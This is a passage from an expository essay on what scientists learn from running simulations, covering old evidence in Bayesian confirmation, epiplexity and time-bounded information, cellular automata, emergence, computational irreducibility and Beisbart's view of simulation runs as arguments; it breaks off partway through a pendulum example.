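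All these guarantees concern the long run. There is no computable bound on how long the prices will take to become accurate, so on any given day the price of a particular sentence could be badly wrong. The algorithm is also extremely slow, and its user can't direct it to concentrate on one question. A meteorologist therefore couldn't use it to decide how likely an unfinished run is to predict rain. But the algorithm does show that a reasoner can be unsure what a known program will output and still meet a demanding standard of rationality, so uncertainty of this kind needn't be a mistake in reasoning.

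### Old evidence and a new run

Logical omniscience also causes trouble when scientists test theories against observations. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't account for. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained the shift, and this counted strongly in the theory's favour. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' theorem seems to forbid this. For a theory T and evidence e, the theorem gives

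Pr(T given e) = Pr(T) × Pr(e given T) / Pr(e).

The *problem of old evidence* arises when everyone already knows e. Pr(e) is then 1, and so is Pr(e given T). The right-hand side of Bayes' theorem is therefore just Pr(T), so e does not change the probability of T.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argued that Einstein became more confident in general relativity because he discovered a logical relation between the theory and the shift in Mercury's perihelion. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen this relation as soon as he thought of the theory. Garber therefore wanted to let the statement "T implies e", where T is the theory and e is the evidence, have a probability between 0 and 1, and to have scientists update on it when they learn it, as they would on an observation.

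To do this without breaking the rules of probability, Garber gave up modelling a scientist who reasons about everything at once in one complete language, and instead treated Bayesian methods as a pocket calculator for particular problems. The user enters "T implies e" as a single sentence, without its internal structure, and the calculator treats it like any other sentence that might be true or false. Garber added the requirement that anyone certain of both T and "T implies e" must also be certain of e. He proved that, with a trivial exception, all such statements of implication can still have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

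A forester can face the same problem with a simulation. Suppose she has two models, A and B, of how fire spreads between patches of forest. She thinks exactly one is right and gives each a probability of 0.5. She has known for years that the forest had a major fire one summer, but the models are so complicated that she can't tell from reading them which one makes that fire more likely. She runs each model thousands of times with that summer's weather and small random variations in the wind. A major fire occurs in 80 percent of A's runs and 20 percent of B's.

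To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that before the runs she thought only two results were possible, this one and its reverse, and considered them equally likely whichever model was right. Each entry below is the product of the probability of a model, the probability of a result, and the probability of the fire given both.

| Result of the runs | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fire has probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
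| Fire has probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 |

Before the runs, both columns add up to 0.25, so the fire on record doesn't favour either model. After the runs, only the first row is left, so the probability of A is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. Her belief in A has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 although she has observed nothing new in the forest. With the opposite result, it would have fallen to 0.2. The two outcomes average 0.5, so she couldn't have expected the runs to favour A.

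Garber notes that if a scientist designs a hypothesis knowing that it will account for some evidence, she shouldn't become more confident in it when it does. Likewise, if the forester had adjusted model A until it reproduced that summer's fire, her initial 0.5 should already have taken the fire into account, and the 80 percent would be no reason to raise it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Garber's approach works. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that it can't solve the problem and that a straightforward classical Bayesian treatment can. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises later attempts to extend the approach to theories that only make the evidence probable, as the forester's models do, and finds them either unsound or poorly motivated. The table does rely on a questionable step, since it uses the probability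 that the fire would have had if she hadn't known about it. But she could also skip the table and put the models' own probabilities for the fire straight into Bayes' theorem:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The two methods give the same answer about where she should end up, but they differ in how they describe her before the runs, when she had the record and both models but hadn't yet worked out how they were related.

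Klir could accept all of this. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 followed from the two models before anyone ran them, apart from a small error due to the finite number of runs. A logically omniscient forester would have given A a probability of 0.8 as soon as she had the models and the record. But this example is harder to reconcile with his wording than the forester's earlier comparison, in which she found a record in the archive that she hadn't seen. This time she had all the evidence from the start, and the runs still gave her good reason to change her mind about the real forest. Any colleague who started with the same probabilities and saw the same results should also have moved to 0.8.

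## Whether computation can create information

Some well-known theorems of information theory seem to rule out what the forester learned from her runs. They resemble Klir's principle but are expressed in bits.

### Three inequalities

The best known is the *data processing inequality*. Let W be tomorrow's weather in some town (rain or no rain), X this evening's barometer reading there, and Y a forecast that a program computes from the reading. Then

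I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Here I(X;W) is the *mutual information* between X and W, the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces one's uncertainty about W. Suppose it rains on half of all days, so someone who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about the next day's weather. The barometer reads low on a quarter of evenings, and it always rains the next day. It reads high on another quarter, and the next day is always dry. On the remaining evenings the reading is in the middle, and the chance of rain is still one half. Checking the barometer therefore removes all the uncertainty half the time and none of it the other half, so I(X;W) is 0.5 bits.

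Now suppose the program forecasts rain for low and middle readings and a dry day for high ones. Its dry forecasts are always right, but a third of its rain forecasts are wrong, and I(Y;W) is only about 0.31 bits. A program that gave a separate chance of rain for each of the three readings would keep all 0.5 bits, but no program could exceed that, however long it ran.

The inequality holds only if X contains everything that connects the forecast with tomorrow's weather. In real forecasting, X has to include the model as well as the readings, because the model's equations and its corrections for known errors are based on many years of observations.

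A related inequality concerns the output by itself:

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

The output of a deterministic function, such as a simulation program, can't have more *entropy* than its input. Entropy is roughly the number of bits it takes on average to record a variable's value. If a simulation starts from 64 coin tosses, the entropy of its output can't exceed 64 bits, even if it prints a million digits, because the tosses can come out in only 2⁶⁴ ways and each way leads to one printout.

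Entropy needs probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a single printout. *Kolmogorov complexity* does. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. For any program f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest version of f, and c is a constant that covers the instructions for joining the two programs and is the same for every x. A printout of the pond's temperature every hour for ten thousand years would have more than 87 million entries. But a few lines of code can produce it, so by this measure it contains hardly anything beyond the rule, the two temperatures at the start and the number of hours.

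None of these definitions limits how long an observer may compute. An observer who could run any program instantly would be logically omniscient about programs and really would learn nothing from the printout.

### Information for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published by Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues in January 2026, proposes a way to measure information for observers with limited computing power. It starts by describing data in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns a probability to every form the data might take. The second identifies the actual data x, using log₂ 1/P(x) bits. That number of bits is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's INF, calculated from the program's probabilities.

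A longer program shortens the total description only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, a program that treats all sequences as equally likely is very short but leaves a million bits to specify. A program that includes the 90 percent figure is slightly longer but leaves only about 469,000 bits.

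Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that finish within T steps. Among these, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data that might have turned up. They then define

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the *epiplexity* of the data (from "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure that an observer with time T would find worth building into a model. H_T is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount that still looks random to that observer. The coin tosses have a lot of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an alternating string of 0s and 1s has very little of either.

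On these definitions, a deterministic computation can create information. The clearest proof concerns *pseudorandom generators*, the programs that supply most of the random numbers in computing. A generator G stretches a random seed of k bits into a string of n bits that no fast program can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. If U_k is the random seed, then

H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c.

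"Poly" stands for polynomial time, the standard of speed that D'Agostino and Floridi applied to tests in logic. The term ε(k) is the small advantage that a fast test might have over guessing, and c is a constant. The theorem concerns what happens as seeds get longer. To illustrate the scale, stretching a 256-bit seed to a million bits would leave the Shannon entropy at 256 bits but raise the time-bounded entropy to nearly a million.

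The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a fast program could often describe the generator's outputs in 20 bits fewer than their length. Because probabilities add up to 1, the program can describe at most one string in 2²⁰, or about a million, this briefly. Coin tosses would almost never produce such a string but the generator often would, so anyone could use the program to tell them apart. That contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. The theorem therefore relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that such generators exist.

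However, a learner gains nothing from this new information. The paper also proves that the epiplexity of the generator's output stays close to a constant, so the computation has added randomness but no structure.

### Three rules for a row of cells

The evidence about structure comes mainly from experiments. Finzi and colleagues used *elementary cellular automata*, in which a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

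The researchers filled a row of 64 cells at random, ran it for 1,000 steps to get past its untypical early behaviour, and called the result X. They then ran it for 48 more steps and called the result Y. They trained language models of various sizes on many such pairs to predict Y from X, and estimated the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy of 100 million tokens (the units a language model predicts) of Y.

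| Rule | What a cell does at each step | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's value, or the opposite if the cell itself or its right neighbour holds 1 | None | Maximal | Practically none |
| 54 | Flips if either neighbour holds 1 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

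Rule 15 is easy because it shifts the row one cell to the right and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so if the row's ends join up, Y is X shifted 48 cells to the right. This fits a general result in the paper that a reversible function cannot add much information if a short, fast program can undo it.

The three rules are alike to an observer with unlimited time. X determines Y under each rule, so Y has no entropy once she knows X, and each rule takes eight bits to write down. Klir's standard doesn't distinguish them either. Epiplexity does, and it is highest for the rule whose behaviour looks most worth studying.

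However, the experiment doesn't quite match the definition. Running a rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, which is far less arithmetic than the larger language models do to predict a single row. The definition covers every program that finishes in time, including the short one that applies the rule. Strictly, Y should therefore have had almost no epiplexity or time-bounded entropy under any of the three rules. The language models didn't find that program for rule 30. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one type of network and one training method as a source of error. They expect it to matter little in most cases, but it matters a great deal for rule 30. They also allow for a version of the definition that covers only models a given training procedure can reach, and their figures fit that version much better.

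Unlike these networks, Simon's modeller already has the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, discusses a deterministic program that simulates financial crises. A risk model trained only on the simulated prices can learn a lot from them. If it also has the program's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply. This should depend on whether the learner has enough compute to run the code.

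### Learning the patterns when the run costs too much

Conway's Game of Life illustrates what someone might learn if she lacks the computing power to run a simulation. The game uses a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce blocks that never change, oscillators that repeat, and gliders that move across the grid.

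An observer with enough time can predict the grid after a thousand steps by applying the rules a thousand times. One with less time can still predict it fairly well if she recognises the gliders, knows how fast they move, and remembers what happens when they collide. But this knowledge takes more bits to write down than the rules do, so the same grids have higher epiplexity for her than for the observer with more time. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence.

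They did see something like it with rule 54. They trained some language models to predict the row after 64 steps directly, and others to write out every fourth row up to that point. On small computing budgets the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly gave the shorter total description and epiplexity dropped, probably because these models had learned to apply the rule itself and had enough computing power to do without shortcuts.

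The paper applies similar reasoning to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited time, a short program called minimax could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, and nobody would need the network. Finzi and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's computation produced the information in the network, and that this information is useful only to players who can't search the whole game. They offer this as an interpretation and didn't measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. The parameter count is a poor substitute because, as they point out, storing a network's weights can take far more bits than the network has learned.

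Mathematics may be similar. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, Suhas Kotha considers all the theorems that Lean, a program for checking proofs, would accept. A short program can generate them by trying every string of symbols and keeping the ones that pass, so by Kolmogorov's measure they contain very little information. A mathematician with limited time would probably do better with a much longer program that stores the most reusable parts of mathematics. This gives a way to measure, in bits, the information that Hintikka argued deduction can provide, though nobody has calculated it for real mathematics.

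### What a run adds about the world

Chess and the Game of Life are unusual because their rules define them, so whatever follows from the rules of chess is true of chess. No model's equations define the atmosphere, and the data processing inequality still applies to forecasts of it. If the readings and the model together carry 0.5 bits of information about tomorrow's rain, the forecast carries at most 0.5 bits, however much epiplexity it has. A simulation with the wrong physics could produce storms with a lot of learnable structure, and someone who studied them would learn a great deal about the simulation but perhaps nothing about the weather.

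*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment from the structure that a bounded observer can extract from data, but uses "epiplexity" for both. Separate names for the two quantities would help.

Even so, a run can make the information in the readings and the model usable, as the agency's run did for Sam, the meteorologist who needed a heat forecast. Similarly, a coded letter and its key together determine the message, but nobody can act on the message until someone decodes the letter. Finzi and colleagues mention an earlier measure, from Yilun Xu and colleagues in 2020, that counts only the information an observer with limited resources can use. They note that the data processing inequality can fail under this measure. So a forecast can help Sam predict more about Thursday without adding to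 what the agency's observations and model already implied.

### Estimates, proofs and usefulness

Nobody can search through every program, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest method compares a network's prediction error on each piece of data when it is first used in training with the error at the end of training, then adds up the differences. If the errors on four pieces are 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits at first, and 3 bits each at the end, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits.

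Finzi and colleagues concede that their simple estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound, and it doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. For the cellular automata they used a stricter method, in which one network learns from data that another generates. This typically takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times higher than the strict one, but the two correlated well in their tests.

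They have proved much less about structure than their experiments suggest. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. The logarithm grows very slowly, from about 20 for a million bits to about 30 for a billion. The proof also doesn't give an example of such data. They think the epiplexity of a program's output can probably exceed the program's length by any amount, but they haven't proved it.

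High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that data will be useful for a particular task. In one experiment, researchers trained language models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, presumably because the model had to work out how the game had reached it. After further training on new tasks, the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but only about equal at solving chess puzzles. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity is a static quantity, which measures the structure available in data but not the irreversible costs of learning it.

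*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves that two representations of the same data can have identical scores on a later approximation to epiplexity, even though one allows perfect classification and the other does no better than chance. The result does not concern the original definition of epiplexity. Similarly, if one bit records whether a photograph shows an animal and another records whether the photographer was indoors, the two could contain equal amounts of information, but only the first would be useful to somebody looking for animals.

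### Self-play and synthetic data

If computation can create learnable structure, a language model might improve by training on problems it sets itself. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small programming tasks. In *deduction* tasks, the model must find the output from a program and an input. In *abduction* tasks, it must find the input from the program and output, and in *induction* tasks, it must find the program from an input and output.

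Induction tasks had much higher estimated epiplexity than the others. Klir's ranking might lead one to expect this, since deduction moves down from structure to behaviour, as a simulation does, and induction moves back up. But epiplexity fluctuated widely over rounds of self-play rather than rising steadily, and the model became worse at solving problems. Liu and colleagues argue that the information already in a closed system limits what it can learn, and that lasting improvement requires material from outside. They caution that the measure "isn't yet widely validated".

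In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) used estimated epiplexity to choose and create training data. They first trained a separate small model on each of five kinds of text and found that the kinds with higher epiplexity tended to give better results on other tasks, though the correlation of 0.88 is suggestive at best because it rests on only five points. They then chose text during training by how much epiplexity it was likely to add. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 43.3 percent accuracy on ten tests, compared with 42.2 percent without selection and 42.8 percent with the best existing method.

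Their experiment with synthetic data is closer to Simon's question. They took two copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained one to write text that would raise the other's epiplexity. After training on this text, the second copy's average score on seven language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7, although it had seen no new human writing. A copy trained on text from an unmodified GPT-2 reached 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity. About 2.2 of the 2.8 points came from a single test of grammatical judgement, on which the original model's scores had varied widely between runs. The synthetic text also made the model slightly worse at predicting real text.

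When Su and colleagues repeated the procedure with random weights in place of GPT-2's, the gain disappeared. GPT-2 had already learned from a large amount of human writing, and generating synthetic text could rearrange what it had learned into a more useful form. The random networks hadn't learned anything to rearrange. AlphaZero also started from random weights, but it had the rules of chess, which determined who won each game.

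## Behaviour that can be found only by running the model

Several well-known simulations have surprised experts who had written every rule themselves. In an early case, at Los Alamos in the 1950s, the physicists Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam wanted a problem to try on MANIAC, one of the first electronic computers. They chose a row of equal masses connected by springs, with both ends fixed. A perfect spring stretched by a length s pulls back with a force proportional to s. They added a small extra term, so that the force in suitable units was s + αs².

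Without the extra term, the chain vibrates like an ideal guitar string. Its motion is a mixture of patterns called modes (a single arch, two arches, and so on), and each mode keeps its energy forever. The extra term lets the modes exchange energy. According to statistical physics, the energy would spread until every mode had the same average energy, and the three men wanted to watch this happen.

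Fermi, Pasta and Ulam put all the energy into the chain's first mode. According to Dauxois, Peyrard and Ruffo's *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam "numerical experiment"*, the higher modes gained energy in turn and the chain seemed to reach a steady state, but one day the team accidentally left the program running. After 157 periods of the first mode, all but 3 percent of the energy had returned to it. Ulam later recalled that this was qualitatively different from what even Fermi had expected (reprinted in *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics*, 2022). The original report, *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I* (Fermi, Pasta and Ulam, 1955), credits Mary Tsingou, who programmed the computer, with sharing in the work but not the writing. Many physicists now add her name to the problem.

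It took about ten years to find a good explanation. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal showed that the first arch breaks up into pulses called solitons, which keep their shapes and from time to time return to their starting positions. Dauxois and colleagues think physicists would have solved the puzzle much sooner if they had looked at the shape of the chain, where the pulses are visible, and not just at the energies of the modes. Morikazu Toda later derived an estimate of the return time, measured in periods of the first mode:

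0.38 N^(3/2) / √(aα),

where N is the number of masses and a is the height of the first arch. With the original values of N = 32, a = 1 and α = 1/4, it gives about 138 periods, fairly close to the 157 in the run. The original expectation wasn't wrong for every chain, either. If the extra term is strong enough, the energy does spread, and quickly.

### Spheres, weather and neighbours

In 1957 Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at the Livermore laboratory in California, reported simulations of *hard spheres*, imaginary balls that bounce off one another and exert no other force. Their program found which two spheres would collide next, moved all the spheres in straight lines until that collision, changed the velocities of the two that collided, and repeated. Many physicists believed that a liquid freezes because its molecules attract one another, and so expected that hard spheres would never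 freeze. Others, following a theory by John Kirkwood, thought they would. Physicists voted on the question at a meeting that year and split about evenly.

In the simulations, the spheres formed a crystal once they filled about half of the available space. This happens because a regular arrangement in a crowded box leaves each sphere more room to move, so there are more ways for the spheres to be ordered than disordered. In 1986 Peter Pusey and William van Megen observed the same effect in a laboratory. They suspended tiny plastic spheres in a liquid, coated so that they wouldn't stick together, and crystals formed at about the same concentration as in the simulations. The simulations had already established what ideal hard spheres do, but the experiment was needed to show that real particles can behave in much the same way.

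In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz accidentally discovered that small differences in his weather model's starting values could grow into large ones. He was repeating part of a run and, to save time, started in the middle with numbers typed from an earlier printout. The printout gave 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. He expected such a small difference to have little effect, and when the two runs diverged he first suspected a faulty machine. The differences were doubling about every four days of simulated weather. At that rate, 0.000127 grows in 48 days to 0.52, which is larger than the number he had typed. Henri Poincaré had described this kind of sensitivity in the motion of planets some seventy years earlier, without a computer. But Lorenz hadn't known that his own equations behaved like this, and his discovery is one reason weather services now run many forecasts from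 slightly different starting points.

Lorenz was right to check the machine, because a surprising result is often a mistake. In the 1960s Nobuhiko Saito and Hajime Hirooka, who did not know of the work at Los Alamos, simulated a similar chain in Japan and also failed to see the expected equilibrium. According to Dauxois and colleagues, they hesitated to publish because they feared they had made errors on the computer. They published after learning that others had found similar results.

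The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is simple enough to run by hand. People from two groups live on a chessboard, one to a square, with some squares empty. Anyone with too few neighbours from their own group moves to an empty square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the board became segregated even when people had only a mild preference for their own group.

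Suppose everyone wants at least a third of their neighbours to be from their own group, and the two groups start on alternate squares of a board. A woman in the middle has four neighbours from her own group and four from the other, so she is content. If three of the four from her own group leave, only one of her five remaining neighbours is from her group, so she moves. The one who stayed now has one fewer neighbour from their own group and may move too, so a few departures can lead to many more.

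The model shows that mild preferences are enough to segregate a board, but not that they segregated any particular city, where the cause might have been discrimination or differences in income. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, points out that investigators can at least test some of the model's assumptions, for example that people know which groups their neighbours belong to.

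### Whether a shortcut exists

How surprising a result is depends on who sees it. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) defines a stronger notion that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. He calls a large-scale property of a system *weakly emergent* if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state, "but only by simulation", meaning by working through the steps one at a time, by computer or by hand.

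One of Bedau's examples is the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in Conway's Game of Life that grows irregularly and throws off gliders. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. He insists that even a being that could calculate enormously faster than we can would still have to go through the steps, so the need for a run doesn't come from human limitations.

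"As far as anyone knows" is weaker than the definition requires. To show that the R pentomino's fate is weakly emergent, Bedau would have to prove that no shorter derivation exists, and he doesn't. It's also unclear what such a proof would mean for a single pattern, since anyone who knows the answer can write a very short program that prints it. In 1984 Bill Gosper published a faster way to run the game, now called Hashlife. It stores the outcomes of small patterns and reuses them, so it can take some patterns trillions of steps ahead without computing every step.

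Bedau later allowed for degrees of weak emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. In a weaker version, a shortcut exists in principle, but people still have to simulate in practice. The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou chain seems to have been such a case until theorists understood it better.

Bedau connects his idea with *computational irreducibility*, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed in the 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with much less work than the process takes. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) describes Wolfram's general principle that most non-trivial systems are computationally irreducible. Wolfram based it largely on experiments with cellular automata, many of which produce patterns that look too complicated to predict.

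However, a pattern that looks random can sometimes be predicted without running every step. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and a random first row produces a pattern that also looks random. But after two steps, each cell depends in the same way on the two cells that were two places away, because the contributions from the middle cancel out. After four steps it depends on the cells four places away, and after 1,024 steps on the cells 1,024 places away. A cell's value at step 1,024 can therefore be worked out from just two cells in the first row.

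Mathematicians have proved some of what Wolfram's principle requires. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that, given more time, computers can solve some problems they can't solve with less, so not every computation can be drastically shortened. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), Zwirn and Delahaye formally defined irreducibility. Roughly, a function is irreducible if nobody can compute its nth value without passing through something close to all the earlier values. They proved that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no method of finding its nth state is faster than simulating it.

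Showing that a particular system meets the definition is much harder. Rule 110 is a natural candidate because Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. This means no general method can answer every question about its eventual behaviour. But it doesn't establish how much work it takes to find the row after a million steps, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) reported that nobody had yet rigorously shown rule 110 to be irreducible in the strict sense. The claim that most complicated systems in nature are irreducible is a much bolder conjecture.

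### Coarser questions

Even if a system is irreducible, people may not need its exact state. Bedau gives two variants of the Game of Life. In one, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. Every starting pattern he describes for this variant soon shrinks to a few small stable or repeating pieces. In the other, a cell needs exactly two live neighbours, and a chaotic mass of cells nearly always spreads across the grid. Someone who has watched a few dozen runs can predict the general outcome of the next one, but still has to run it to learn which cells will be alive.

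In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld look for exact shortcuts of this kind. They divide a row of cells into blocks of N cells and give each block a single new value, which throws away some of the detail. They then look for a simpler rule that acts on the blocks. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and running the new rule for one step.

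Rule 146 is an example. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This works because three 1s in a row can arise under rule 146 only from five 1s in a row at the step before, so a long stretch of 1s loses a cell from each end at every step. One can therefore work out how long such a stretch will last without running the rule, although the cells around it may be very hard to predict.

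Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they did not simplify were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and equivalents. (Rule 30 is also the one on which the language models made no progress in the epiplexity experiment.) In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they say they suspect they had too little computing power to simplify these 16.

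The figure of 240 overstates how easy prediction is. One simplification of rule 110 gives a block of five cells the value 1 if it is 01010 and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so after the first step every block is 0 forever. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) correctly cites rule 110 as a system that becomes much simpler and predictable when one ignores the details, but the prediction is only that 01010 won't appear. Other simplifications keep more detail but simplify the system less. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block values, or about 28 percent, because the differences between them didn't matter in the long run.

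Finding the shortcuts also required many runs. To test a block size of N, they ran the original rule for N steps on every possible row of 3N cells, or 4,096 rows for blocks of four. Once a simplification passed this finite test, it held for rows of any length and for any number of steps.

Chaotic systems show a similar contrast. Consider the rule

x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)),

which keeps x between 0 and 1. It is chaotic, yet it has an exact solution. If x(0) = sin²θ, then x(t) = sin²(2ᵗθ). The formula saves the intermediate steps, but it doubles any error in θ each time t increases by one. After 30 steps, the error is about a billion times larger, so someone who knows the starting value to only nine decimal places can no longer predict x. Chaos and computational irreducibility are therefore different obstacles. The long-run statistics, however, are easy. From almost any starting value, x spends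 exactly a third of its time below 1/4.

Lorenz's two runs produced different weather on particular days, but their averages over many simulated years should have been nearly the same. Nobody has a formula for the averages of a realistic weather model, so researchers still have to run the model to find them. Unlike a forecast for a particular day, this doesn't require knowing the starting state exactly.

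### In principle and in practice

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that people can't do these derivations unaided. Manfred Stöckler wrote in 2000 that a simulation contains nothing people couldn't in principle work out without computers. This is true of the Los Alamos chain, if "in principle" allows enough time. MANIAC performed about 10,000 operations a second. A person who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than eleven years to do what it did in an hour.

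In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls remarks like Stöckler's a "philosophical fantasy". He accepts arguments about what is possible in principle for some purposes, such as showing that something could never be known. But he thinks they idealise scientists too much when the question is what science can find out. A prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, whatever its equations implied. He adds that if human limits count when we say that people can't see atoms, they should count here too.

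Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, agree that computers have greatly extended the mathematics that scientists can use. They deny that this creates a new philosophical problem, and describe the difficulties special to simulation as "mostly of a mathematical or psychological" nature. One of their examples is a pendulum with a joint in the middle, whose equations mathematicians can solve only numerically. If someone found a formula for its motion next year, they argue, the symbols for angle and momentum would still refer to the same things. Humphreys also objects to their remark about a future computer that calculates every state "in no time at all". But Frigg and Reiss were arguing only that the time a computation takes doesn't affect what its output represents, and one can accept that and still agree with Humphreys that slow forecasts are useless.

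Much of this dispute is about what counts as philosophy. Humphreys has the better argument about what scientists can learn, because the limits of people and machines determine which consequences of a model anyone discovers. Bedau makes the stronger claim that even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the steps. It would be remarkable if someone proved this for a realistic model, but a run can be informative whether or not the claim is true. Physicists can now use Toda's formula to estimate when the energy in the chain will return, but nobody had the formula in 1955, and without the run physicists would have had little reason to look for one.

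## Simulation runs as arguments

When no shortcut exists, a person or machine has to work through a model step by step. Beisbart thinks the steps of a simulation run form an argument, with premises about the target system's initial state and the rules by which it changes, and a conclusion about its later states. On his view, scientists learn from a run as people learn from any other argument, by reaching a conclusion they hadn't reached before.

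Beisbart modelled this view on the philosopher John Norton's account of thought experiments. In the most famous one, Galileo supposes that heavy stones fall faster than light ones and imagines tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so Galileo can conclude that it is false without dropping any stones. Norton explains this by saying that a thought experiment is an argument in picturesque form. He defended this account by writing out many examples as arguments, including some that others had offered him as counterexamples.

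Critics reply that such reconstructions can lose some of a thought experiment's force, and that imagining a scene feels different from producing a logical argument. Beisbart shares some of these doubts, because people often seem to know intuitively what would happen in an imagined case. He thinks simulations fit the account better, because their results come from a long series of small calculations rather than from intuition.

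His *reconstruction thesis* is that every run corresponds to an argument that justifies the result exactly as well as the run does. His *practice thesis* is that running the program carries out that argument.

### A pendulum in two steps

Beisbart's example is a piece of gum that hangs from a ceiling on a thread and swings. His model includes friction and a periodic push. Without them, the equation of motion is

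φ″ = −(g/l) sin φ,

where φ is the angle between the thread and the vertical, φ″ is its acceleration, g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of the thread. If the thread is about 9.8 metres long and we measure time in seconds, g/l is 1. Suppose the gum starts at rest at an angle of 1 radian, or about 57 degrees.

The program uses the Euler method, which moves forward in short intervals, here a tenth of a second, and treats the velocity and acceleration as constant within each. The argument has four premises:

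- P1: At the start, the angle is 1.
- P2: At the start, the angular velocity is 0.
- P3: Over each interval, the angle changes by 0.1 times the velocity at the start of the interval.
- P4: Over each interval, the velocity changes by −0.1 times the sine of the angle at the start of the interval.

The first two steps are as follows. (The calculation keeps more decimals than the table shows.)

| Time | Angle | Velocity |
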